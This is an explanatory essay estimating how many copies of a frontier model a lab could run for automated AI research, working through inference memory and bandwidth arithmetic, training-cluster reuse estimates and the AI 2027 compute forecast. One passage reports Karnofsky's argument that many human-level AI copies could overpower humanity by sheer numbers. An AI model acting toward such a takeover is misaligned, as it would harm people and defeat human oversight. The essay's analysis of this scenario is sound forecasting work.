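# How many copies of a frontier model automated AI research would run, and how much of a lab's compute they would use

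## What counts as a copy, and how compute is converted into copies

Automated AI research is research on AI in which AI models propose the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. A company that gives this work to its strongest model (its "frontier model") would run many copies side by side, much as it now employs many researchers. The number of copies depends on how much computing power, or compute, the company's chips provide and how much of it the company can spare. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong about AI systems as capable as people, explains that the effect of such systems depends on how many can run. If each needs a great deal of compute, only a few can run and the world changes little at first. A hundred million of them, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be like adding 100 million workers to a US workforce of 135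 million full-time employees.

Published estimates range from thousands of copies to hundreds of millions, and to almost two billion for models that need less compute to run. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about hardware and about the future, but much of it arises because estimators count different things and call them by the same few words (copy, agent, instance, worker).

### One set of weights, many copies

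A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and it takes months on a large cluster of chips. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. The weights stay fixed during inference, so a company can load the same file onto any number of groups of chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and says that frontier models commonly train on tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), while each running instance needs only a few dozen.

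An instance in that sense is a replica, one full set of the weights loaded on one group of chips. A session is a single running stream of work with its own instructions and history, such as one coding agent fixing one bug. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts agents as continuously running sessions. The number of sessions a replica serves at the same time, typically many, is its batch size.

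One replica of a model can serve many sessions at once, so the number of copies depends on which we count. The benchmarking project aistack, run by the research centre imec, tested how many programmers' coding agents could share one machine. In aistack's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?* (2026), a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips held one replica of GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and served 24 sessions at once. The machine has 1.5 terabytes (TB) of memory, and the weights of a larger model, Kimi K3, take up 1.4 TB, which would have left no room for sessions. The team therefore ran Kimi K3 on eight B300 chips with 2.3 TB in total, where one replica served 16 sessions.

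Neither count measures how much work gets done. Kimi K3 took about 50 per cent longer per task than GLM-5.2 but solved 86 per cent of the tasks, compared with GLM-5.2's 62.5 per cent (aistack has some doubts about K3's score, since K3 may have been trained on the test problems). Comparing AI output with human labour requires a third unit, the human-equivalent worker, which is the amount of model output that matches one person's working day on tasks the model can do.

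There is no agreed way to set that amount. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates it in two ways. The first counts the words a person thinks, about 380 a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second uses tasks timed by METR, an organisation that compares AI systems with people on software work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour human day would be worth 0.8 to 8 million tokens. Li and Bye compare hours instead of tokens. A session that never stops runs 168 hours a week, which equals 4.2 forty-hour weeks.

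The number of workers a copy equals depends heavily on the measure used. One session writing 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. That equals 18 workers by thinking speed, about four by hours, and between half a worker and five workers by the METR tasks.

### Reading the input, then writing token by token

What the chips do during inference determines how many sessions fit on a replica and how fast each one runs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the steps for Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model with a trillion parameters. Only 32 billion of those are active for any one token, because the model sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. Stored at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 500 gigabytes (GB). Epoch AI puts them on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which has 13.4 terabytes (TB) of fast memory, can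 move 576 TB a second between memory and processors, and can perform 720 million billion floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, a second.

Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole input at once. The chips read each weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights. Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic for an 8,000-token input takes the whole rack about one millisecond. Prefill also produces a KV cache (for "keys and values"), which stores intermediate results for every token so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them each time it generates a token. The cache for this input takes up about 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token.

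The model then writes its output, a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the model must produce them one at a time, and the chips fetch the weights again for each one. Moving 500 GB at 576 TB a second takes 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one session's next token takes two operations for each of 32 billion active parameters, which the rack can finish in about a ten-thousandth of a millisecond, so the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. When only a few sessions are running, the chips can skip the parts of the model that no token needs, but fetching the rest still takes longer than the arithmetic. Writing speed therefore usually depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data, rather than on its computing power; aistack's *What is your GPU* says "almost always".

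Batching puts the idle processors to use. Once the weights have arrived from memory, the chips can apply them to the next token of every session in the batch, so 500 sessions can share one load of the weights. Schreiber, in an analysis for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes the weights as setting a fixed minimum time for each step, to which the KV caches add. Each session has its own cache, which grows with the length of its history.

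By Epoch AI's arithmetic, running more sessions at once raises a rack's total output only up to about 870 sessions, if each reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. For B sessions, the computing takes 1.5 × B milliseconds and the memory traffic takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds. Good serving software overlaps the two, so the slower one determines the speed. Below about 870 sessions, the memory traffic takes longer. Most of it comes from reading the weights, which all sessions share. Above 870, the processors are full, and another session only slows the rest. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the limit drops to 130 sessions.

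Epoch AI's example treats each request as a fresh input, but a research agent returns to the same history repeatedly, adding a little each time. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, replayed 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its runs of the downloadable model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. Nearly all the input was already in the KV cache. Serving agents therefore involves processing less new input than Epoch AI's example implies, but storing and moving far more cache.

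### Converting computing power into tokens

The simpler of the two standard conversions ignores memory:

*tokens per second = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)*

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak computing power that the work really uses. For an invented lab with round numbers:

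- chips: 100,000
- peak per chip: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly one Nvidia H100
- utilisation: 10 per cent
- active parameters: 100 billion

The chips perform 10¹⁹ useful operations a second and each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the lab gets 50 million tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per session, that is enough to run a million sessions at once.

The formula counts every token the model processes, including new input, so treating the result as output alone overestimates the number of sessions. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 per cent for OpenAI's inference, and that range alone changes the answer by a factor of six. When Epoch fitted its Kimi model to 111 real benchmark runs, it found that chips reached 65 per cent of peak computing power when computing was the bottleneck and 30 per cent of peak bandwidth when memory was. The time processors spend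 waiting for memory lowers their average utilisation.

"Utilisation" can also mean the share of the day in which the chips have any work to do. aistack cites figures of 15 to 22 per cent for companies' internal developer tools, because programmers go home at night. A lab running research agents continuously should avoid most of that loss.

Because labs own several generations of chips, estimators convert them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, defines the unit by processing performance, so a newer B200 chip at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the same unit by default. The unit suits training, which is heavy on arithmetic, but it can be very misleading for running agents, and Dean uses memory bandwidth instead to count copies.

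Tests show how large the error is. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 chip, from the same generation as the B200, served 57.5 coding agents at 30 tokens a second, while an H200 served 1.4. The H200 has the same computing power as an H100 but more memory. Measured in H100e, the GB300 should have served two or three times as many agents as the H200, but it served 41 times as many. Part of the gap arose because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up for the test, while the benchmark's organisers put together the H200 set-up themselves. But Quilici and colleagues also found that the H200 could not compete at high volumes, which they attribute to its lack of memory.

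*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that rates chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this index, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. An estimate that extrapolates computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e) will therefore tend to undercount the agents that new chips can run.

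### Converting memory into sessions

The other conversion starts from a single replica and takes two lines:

*maximum sessions = (memory − weights) ÷ KV cache per session*

*tokens per second for each session = memory bandwidth ÷ (weights + all KV caches)*

The first line depends on memory capacity. Quilici and colleagues report that eight B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, kept about 43 million tokens of KV cache in fast memory while serving 384 sessions, or about 112,000 tokens per session. Eight B200 chips held 22 million tokens. The B300 machine has 50% more memory but held about twice the cache because the weights take up the same space on both machines. At half a byte per parameter, they fill 0.8 TB, leaving 0.7 TB on the B200 machine and 1.5 TB on the B300 machine.

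The second line is a matter of time. To write one token for every session, the chips must move the weights once and every cache once. For a worked example, take a replica that fills a whole rack, with figures close to those of 72 GB300 chips:

- memory: 20 TB
- bandwidth: 600 TB a second, of which 30 per cent is usable, so 180
- weights: 1 TB (2 trillion parameters at half a byte)
- KV cache: 4 GB per session, or about 115,000 tokens of history at Kimi K2.6's rate

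There is room for 19 TB of caches, hence 4,750 sessions. The operator need not fill it.

| Sessions | Data moved for each step | Tokens per second, each session | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 TB | 90 | 22,500 |
| 1,000 | 5 TB | 36 | 36,000 |
| 4,750 | 20 TB | 9 | 42,750 |

The bottom row has 19 times as many "copies" as the top row but not quite twice the output. A count of sessions therefore means little unless the estimator also states their speed.

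The computing-power formula can be used to check the middle row. If 50 billion parameters are active, writing 36,000 tokens a second takes 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about a third of one per cent of the rack's capacity. Processing new input adds to that, and agents' work involves much more input than output, but the calculation shows how heavily an estimate based on computing power alone depends on the utilisation figure, since that figure is the only part of the estimate that accounts for memory.

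The table omits speculative decoding, which many real systems use. A small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single step. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The table also omits a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token, which Epoch AI includes in its fit to real runs and which would cut the 90 in the top row to about 62. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses a fuller model that includes network bandwidth and latency to find the highest speed available at each cost per token.

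### More sessions or faster ones

Benchmarks confirm this trade-off. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions, with an average input of 27,000 tokens, and adds agents until their speed falls below a set limit. The limits of 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second were chosen to match service tiers already on sale. NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 agents per chip comes from this benchmark and works out at about 4,100 per rack. A history of 27,000 tokens needs roughly 1 GB of cache. With 4,100 such sessions, the formula predicts that the rack in the example would give each one 35 tokens a second, surprisingly close to the 30 that NVIDIA reports. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the tested system used speculative decoding and its agents spent part of their time waiting for tools.

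Running agents more slowly allows almost proportionally more of them, at least at low speeds. NVIDIA reports 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power at 30 tokens a second, and the trade publication Forkast gives 91,507 at 20. Cutting the speed by a third therefore allows about half again as many agents, while total output barely changes. In the later *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, Artificial Analysis made the full curve of total output against speed per request its main result.

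A lab automating its research would have to pick a point on that curve. Many slow sessions suit work that divides into independent pieces, such as trying a thousand variants of an experiment. A long chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the last, finishes sooner only if the session runs faster, which reduces the lab's total output. Dean's forecast for the end of 2027 in AI 2027 leans towards speed, with about a million copies each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

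### Where the estimates part ways

With the same two formulas in hand, estimators can still end up orders of magnitude apart, because four inputs are theirs to choose.

One difference between the estimates is whose chips they count. Li and Bye start from all the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers are likely to ship worldwide from 2025 through 2027. Dean counts only the chips of a single leading company, which he expects to hold 15 to 20 per cent of global AI compute by the end of 2027. This difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of five or more.

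The choice of model matters at least as much. On the same projected hardware, Li and Bye estimate tens to hundreds of millions of sessions with today's most capable models and 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders use other models as proxies. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, for Anthropic's largest model.

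Converting compute into human-equivalent workers rather than sessions also requires an estimate of how many tokens correspond to a day of human work. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 and the top of its METR range differ by a factor of 33, and better hardware data won't narrow this gap.

The last factor is the share of the chips that research agents get. Epoch AI estimates that about 44 per cent of OpenAI's compute went to inference of every kind in 2025, most of it for customers. For 2027, Dean allocates 6 per cent of a company's compute to running its AI researchers and 35 per cent to the experiments they propose. The experiments need this compute because testing an idea about AI usually means training a model, which uses the same chips.

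## Reusing the training cluster: the argument for millions of copies

The oldest estimates of how many copies a company could run divide the compute used to train the model by the compute needed to run one copy. Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model must already have enough chips to run a very large number of copies, and the estimates don't require a forecast of its chip purchases.

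Holden Karnofsky made this calculation in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, to show that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by force of numbers. He took his inputs from the "biological anchors" report by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much compute human-level AI would need. He assumed a system that arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second to run. The training compute could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for one year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

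Karnofsky regarded this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money and the company could spend it on more chips. But the number depends heavily on his assumptions. He assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the compute in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the same training compute would run about 30 million copies for a year. If the company did all that training in 100 days instead of a year, it would need a cluster 3.65 times as large, which could run more than a billion copies at once under Karnofsky's assumption about compute per copy.

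### Why the size of the model drops out

Karnofsky had to guess the training cost and the running cost separately. For language models, both depend on the number of active parameters, which makes the calculation much simpler.

Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Training on one token takes about 6. Two of them go on the forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and four on the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change to make the prediction better. For a model with N active parameters that trains on D tokens in T seconds:

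*training compute = 6 × N × D*

*computing power in use during training = 6 × N × D ÷ T*

*tokens per second afterwards = (6 × N × D ÷ T) ÷ (2 × N) = 3 × D ÷ T*

The model's size, N, cancels because doubling it doubles both the compute needed to run the model and the computing power the lab needed to train it on the same text in the same time. During training, the cluster was already passing D ÷ T tokens through the model every second and doing three times as much work on each one as inference requires.

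A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) could afterwards process about 5.2 million tokens a second with that model. That is enough to run about 500,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each, or about 100,000 at 50.

Bigger models therefore don't by themselves mean fewer copies. In practice they have tended to mean more, because a lab that enlarges its model usually trains it on more text. Most of the early estimates rely on the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a DeepMind model, under which a lab gets the most from its training compute with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A hundred times more training compute then allows ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and the training cluster can run ten times as many copies. A lab that trains a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends gets even more copies from the same compute.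 Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats this pattern as increasing returns to scale, because twice the compute can double output simply by running more copies, before any gain from a better model.

### Davidson, Finnveden and Amodei

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to a real model in 2023. He estimated that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 over roughly four months. OpenAI had not published the model's size, so he inferred about 500 billion parameters from the Chinchilla rule. By his estimate, the cluster could produce 3 million tokens a second or somewhat more, enough for 300,000 copies of GPT-4 each writing about 10 words a second. He assumed each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, so he expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

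Continuing Davidson's series to Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP gives about 55 million copies. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from how much compute each copy needs to run. Davidson's models need more as their training compute grows, while Karnofsky fixed the amount per copy in advance.

Lukas Finnveden, also at Open Philanthropy, wrote out the general formula and used it to estimate a minimum number of copies. He imagined a model trained for a year on a quarter of all the world's AI computing power at the time, 10²¹ FLOP a second. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would have about 11 trillion parameters, and its cluster could process 23 million tokens a second, or about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens a second. Any model that needed more training would have a cluster that could run even more copies. The number would also rise if the model had to learn from long tasks, such as ones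 where it must work for an hour before the trainers can tell whether it succeeded. Such training uses far more compute for each piece of feedback, but the finished model needs no more compute to run.

Finnveden concluded that AI should overtake human researchers while each token is still worth much less than one second of a researcher's thought, though people who quote the large numbers often leave this out. The world has far fewer than 23 million AI researchers, so if a token were worth a full second, AI would already be doing more research than people do. A system at the earlier stage would make up for weaker thinking with volume. It might reason for a long time, split problems into small parts, or generate many solutions and keep the best. On this view, "500,000 copies" describes the scale of the output, not the equivalent of 500,000 researchers.

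The best-known version of the argument is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He wrote that a company could repurpose the resources that trained a powerful model to run "millions of instances" of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He said that number matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, and he called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

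Amodei published no calculation for the number of instances. On their speed, he pointed out that current systems could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20, and that the effects of larger models and faster chips on speed had so far roughly cancelled out. A 500-word page in 20 seconds is about 33 tokens a second. By the formula, every million instances at that speed would require a training run of about 95 trillion tokens in 100 days, more than six times the text in the example above. That is a large run but not an absurd one, given how fast clusters have grown.

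### Serving is harder on the chips than training

All of these token counts depend on the chips doing as much useful arithmetic per second when they serve the model as when they train it (equal utilisation). They usually do much less when serving. Training resembles prefill, because the lab already has all the text and the chips can process many tokens in parallel. Generating new text is decode, where memory is usually the bottleneck. The formula leaves out both memory and the network limits in Erdil's model.

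The 72-chip rack from the earlier memory example shows roughly how large the error is. Suppose a lab trained that model, with its 50 billion active parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, using chips that ran at 30 per cent of their peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Training would have taken just under ten racks. By the formula, those racks could then run about 580,000 copies at 9 tokens a second. If each session has a history of 115,000 tokens, they have enough memory for only about 46,000 copies.

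So the formula is too high by a factor of about twelve in this case. Shorter histories or speculative decoding would narrow the gap.

Some training chips are also poorly suited to serving large models. Nesov writes in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that eight-chip servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 closely link 0.6 to 1.4 TB of memory, whereas a GB200 or GB300 rack links 14 to 20 TB. A lab can train a large model across thousands of the smaller servers, but Nesov writes that to serve a model on them, the lab must either keep it smaller or pay more. He expected this to limit OpenAI to a comparatively small flagship, GPT-5, until it had enough of the new racks in mid to late 2026. Davidson's figure of tenfold growth in parameters per generation does not account for this limit.

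Finnveden noted two corrections that would raise the count instead. A lab can store the weights less precisely for serving than for training, or it can train a smaller model to imitate the large one. I don't expect these to cancel the memory problem for agents with long histories, though they might for short tasks.

The training cluster may not be available to run copies. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* asks where the company would train its next model if the current one were using all the training chips. The magazine guesses, extremely roughly by its own account, that a lab gives about 60 per cent of its compute to customers, 30 per cent to training the next model and 10 per cent to experiments. Competition for training chips matters most if the copies are supposed to improve AI quickly, since they need chips to train whatever they invent.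 A lab could instead run copies on chips that serve customers, or rent more, but then the size of the last training run would no longer determine the number of copies.

### Five methods in *Counting AGIs*

The LessWrong essay *Counting AGIs* uses five methods to estimate how much compute a copy needs. Four produce a count, and the fifth adjusts those counts for systems that need more tokens than a person would to do the same work. The table gives the results for 2030. The methods that count tokens treat one worker as equivalent to 13.3 tokens a second, which matches Davidson's figure of 10 words a second.

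| Basis for the cost of a copy | Copies in 2030 | If each needs 1,000 times as many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ratio of training compute to cost per token | 52,000 to 518,000 | 52 to 518 |
| GPT-4's cost per token, unchanged | 6.1 billion | 6.1 million |
| The human brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | 22 million | 22,000 |
| Estimated output of H100 chips | 19.6 million | 19,600 |

The top row is equivalent to the 3 × D ÷ T formula. Holding the ratio constant fixes the amount of training text at GPT-4's level, about 2 trillion tokens if the model used all its parameters for every token and 20 trillion if it used a tenth of them. The count therefore stays the same however much compute the lab adds. The essay rightly calls this its least appealing method.

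The 6.1 billion figure comes from assuming instead that the cost per token never rises. The number of copies then grows as fast as training compute, which the essay projects will be about 9,000 times GPT-4's by 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in 2024 that costs would stay roughly flat, because GPT-4 was by then cheaper to use than GPT-3 had been at its release. He expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

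The estimate from chips is the best grounded of the four because it starts from a figure for GPT-4 (256 tokens a second per H100) that already reflects memory limits. The essay then assumes a model with 100 times the parameters and a company with 102 million H100-equivalents. The resulting count is 19.6 million, or 65 million if future chips overcome more of their memory limits. But the 102 million H100-equivalents are everything the company owns, so this count does not depend on reusing a training cluster.

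*Counting AGIs* concludes that the first population would probably be between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving figures towards the upper end. The average of all its estimates is 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. These averages deserve little weight because they combine estimates for every year from 2025 to the mid-2030s. The right-hand column of the table deserves more weight, because a thousandfold difference in the tokens a task needs changes the answer more than most disagreements about hardware do.

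### Automated researchers against human ones

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the compute used to train a frontier model in early 2025 could run hundreds of thousands of copies at about ten words a second, and that the compute used for training within a few years would run many millions. They expect AI output to equal that of millions of top researchers by the time AI can do every task in AI software research.

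Eth and Davidson estimate that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people do AI software research of some kind. Most of them don't work on the most advanced models, and few are close to the best in the field. The relevant group is therefore much smaller, and Eth and Davidson conclude that automated researchers would soon outnumber it by orders of magnitude.

The comparison holds only if each copy, at ten words a second, matches a top researcher. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first system able to do the work might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts. They still expect the equivalent of millions of experts soon afterwards, as the cost of running such a system falls.

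### If expert work needs long reasoning

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, focused on this difficulty in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, written at the end of 2024. Earlier estimates had treated a model's ability as fixed once training ended. OpenAI's o3 had just shown that a model could do considerably better by using more compute on each problem, even if it used much of that compute inefficiently. A company might therefore reach expert performance sooner by having a smaller model reason at great length, but it could run few copies at that point.

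Greenblatt's calculation uses money in place of FLOP:

- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour.
- Spending triples each year, so after three years it reaches about $15 million an hour.
- A top human expert costs $300 an hour, and the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, $3,000.
- The company can therefore run 5,000 such systems at once.
- Each works about four times as many hours as a person, which makes 20,000 human-equivalents.

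The spending figure has held up well. Greenblatt's path implies about $5 million an hour for 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of that year, or about $4.6 million an hour. The tenfold cost is an assumption, and at a hundred times the human cost there would be 2,000 human-equivalents instead of 20,000. Running 20,000 would also take all of the company's compute. With only the 30 per cent that Inference Magazine assigns to training, there would be 6,000.

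The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, makes a similar argument in its report on inference scaling. It adds that the weights of such a model would be worth less to a thief who lacked the chips to run it.

Present systems give the objection some support. Eth and Davidson note that reasoning models improve significantly when each copy gets much more compute, which is the pattern Greenblatt's argument depends on. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. A lab therefore cannot yet add workers simply by running more sessions of today's best models. The test does not show whether longer reasoning or a better model will close the gap. Only longer reasoning would make the early copies scarce, because each copy would use more compute.

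Greenblatt also doubts that a company would run every system at expert level even if it could. Depending on how quickly the benefit of extra reasoning falls off, it might get more research from a larger number of runs that each use less compute, or from finishing tasks sooner. In the discussion below his post, one commenter compared excellent workers at ten times the human cost with moderately good ones at a hundredth of it. The company could have a thousand of the cheaper workers for the price of one excellent one. The cheaper workers might be good enough to try out many small variations on a training method, but perhaps not to work out why a method fails.

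Another commenter questioned measuring AI labour in human-equivalents, because an AI that is 10 per cent better than people at conceptual work might be 1,000 per cent better at work it can do quickly and in parallel, and no single number would describe both. Greenblatt replied that the count is still useful as a lower bound if the system is at least as good as top experts at everything. He agreed that it may not make sense for earlier systems, which are strong in some parts of research and weak in others.

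### How long the shortage would last

The main reply to Greenblatt, and a point he stresses himself, is that the price of a given level of performance falls very fast. About a year and a half after GPT-4, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini cost about a hundredth as much and was perhaps as capable overall. That is a twentyfold improvement a year, though Greenblatt admits he chose the example because it was striking. Eth and Davidson cite an informal analysis in which the number of tokens a dollar buys at equal performance doubled about every 3.6 months from November 2021. Epoch AI's measurement of September 2026 is close to that, with the price falling about 47 per cent per quarter, or roughly thirteenfold in a year.

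Prices fall because of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as more efficient software, but a lab running its own model on chips it already owns benefits only from the software. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and they think research by AI could shorten that to a month or two.

The table shows how long each rate would take to turn Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents into a million, a fiftyfold increase.

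| Rate of improvement | Time to reach one million |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency doubles every six months | 34 months |
| Prices fall 47 per cent per quarter | 18 months |
| The same, and spending triples each year | 13 months |
| Efficiency rises fiftyfold a year (Greenblatt) | 12 months |
| Efficiency doubles every one to two months | 6 to 11 months |

Greenblatt guessed, in reply to a commenter, that the scarce period would last three months or less. Even his fiftyfold rate would raise 20,000 copies only to about 53,000 in that time, so he must expect either much faster progress once AI does the research or an end to the shortage well before there are a million copies. We can't tell from past prices which is more likely, because they come from a period when people did most of the work. Past prices also reflect how quickly companies made existing abilities cheaper. It might be easier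 to cut the cost of the first expert-level system because, as Greenblatt suggests, very long reasoning probably wastes a lot of compute.

If expert work does need long reasoning, it is more reasonable to expect thousands or tens of thousands of expert-equivalents in the first few months than millions. *Counting AGIs* estimates that the human workforce behind recent progress numbers between thousands and tens of thousands, so a single company could still roughly match it, while also running far more sessions of models that need less compute on routine work.

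Within a year or two, the same company could have millions of expert-equivalents, although each additional one would probably help less than the one before. By then it could also use its compute for longer reasoning again, this time to get work that no human expert could do. Greenblatt expects such superhuman systems to be scarce and expensive just as expert-level ones become plentiful.

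## AI 2027: hundreds of thousands of copies on 6 per cent of the compute

Romeo Dean's April 2025 forecast starts with all the compute a leading AI company is likely to have and divides it among the company's uses, including running AI researchers. It therefore addresses whether the company could spare the compute, which estimates based on a training cluster leave open. The forecast is the most detailed projection for a single company. Dean wrote it to support AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027. The *Research* page of the AI 2027 website gives the result as hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants by 2027.

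### From the world's chips to one company's researchers

The forecast for the end of 2027 is a chain of three numbers:

- The world has 100 million H100e of AI compute.
- The leading company uses 15 to 20 per cent of it, or 15 to 20 million H100e.
- The company spends 6 per cent of its share on running AI researchers, or about 1 million H100e.

Dean's world total assumes that computing power per unit area of silicon grows 1.35-fold a year and that production of AI silicon grows 1.65-fold a year. Together these multiply the stock by about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025. Production depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, but subtracts some of that growth because newer designs are harder to make. Silicon does not limit production before 2028, since in 2023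 AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer. Factories would make 60 million of the 100 million H100e during 2027, so even a short delay that year would lower the total considerably.

Dean uses OpenAI to illustrate the company's share. OpenAI had about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, and in the forecast it reaches 20 per cent three years later, mostly by taking share from smaller companies. Its compute therefore grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year, faster than the world's.

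In AI 2027, the share of the company's compute used to run AI researchers rises from 1 per cent in 2024 to 3 per cent in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 6 per cent in 2027. It stays at 6 per cent because additional researchers would have too little compute for their experiments. The 2026 share is 160,000 of the company's 4 million H100 equivalents.

The table gives Dean's figures for each quarter of 2027. The last column is the product of the two before it.

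| Quarter of 2027 | H100e for AI researchers | Model size (parameters) | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 69 million |
| Second | 600,000 | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 116 million |
| Third | 800,000 | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 180 million |
| Fourth | 1 million | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 258 million |

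These counts are lower than the millions of copies in the training-cluster estimates, but each copy is much faster. In Davidson's estimate, each copy writes 10 words a second, or about 13.3 tokens. At that speed, it would take 5 million copies to match AI 2027's output in the first quarter and 19 million in the fourth.

In the scenario, the model shrinks during the year because AI researchers find much more efficient algorithms. By December a model with 2 trillion parameters far surpasses January's model with 10 trillion. Dean roughly extrapolates the starting size from an outside estimate that GPT-4o has 200 billion active parameters. Dean multiplies that estimate by the square root of 1,000, because the new model uses about 1,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, and rounds the result up from 6.3 trillion to 10 trillion.

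### The chip calculation

Dean bases the copy counts on a hypothetical chip. In the forecast, leading companies use AI to design their own inference chips by 2027. A typical one has silicon equal in area to 60 H100s, the computing power of 100 H100s, the bandwidth of 200 (720 TB a second) and 17.8 TB of memory. The company has 4,000 of these chips for its AI researchers in the first quarter of 2027 and 10,000 in the fourth.

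To run as many copies as possible, the company loads one replica on each chip and fills the remaining memory with sessions:

- weights: 10 trillion parameters at half a byte each, or 5 TB
- memory left for KV caches: 12.8 TB, less 1.8 TB for other purposes, or 11 TB
- KV cache: 25 GB per session, for an average history of 20,000 tokens
- sessions per chip: 11 TB ÷ 25 GB = 440
- speed: 720 TB a second ÷ 16 TB of weights and caches = 45 tokens a second

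A thousand chips could then run 440,000 copies, each thinking a little over three times as fast as a human. Dean puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second.

To run the copies as fast as possible, the company spreads each replica over ten chips and gives it ten sessions. Each step moves the weights and ten small caches, about 5.3 TB in total, and the ten chips move 7,200 TB a second, so each session generates 1,350 tokens a second, about 100 times human speed. However, a thousand chips run only 1,000 sessions this way. Each copy is 30 times faster than in the slow arrangement, but total output is about 15 times lower.

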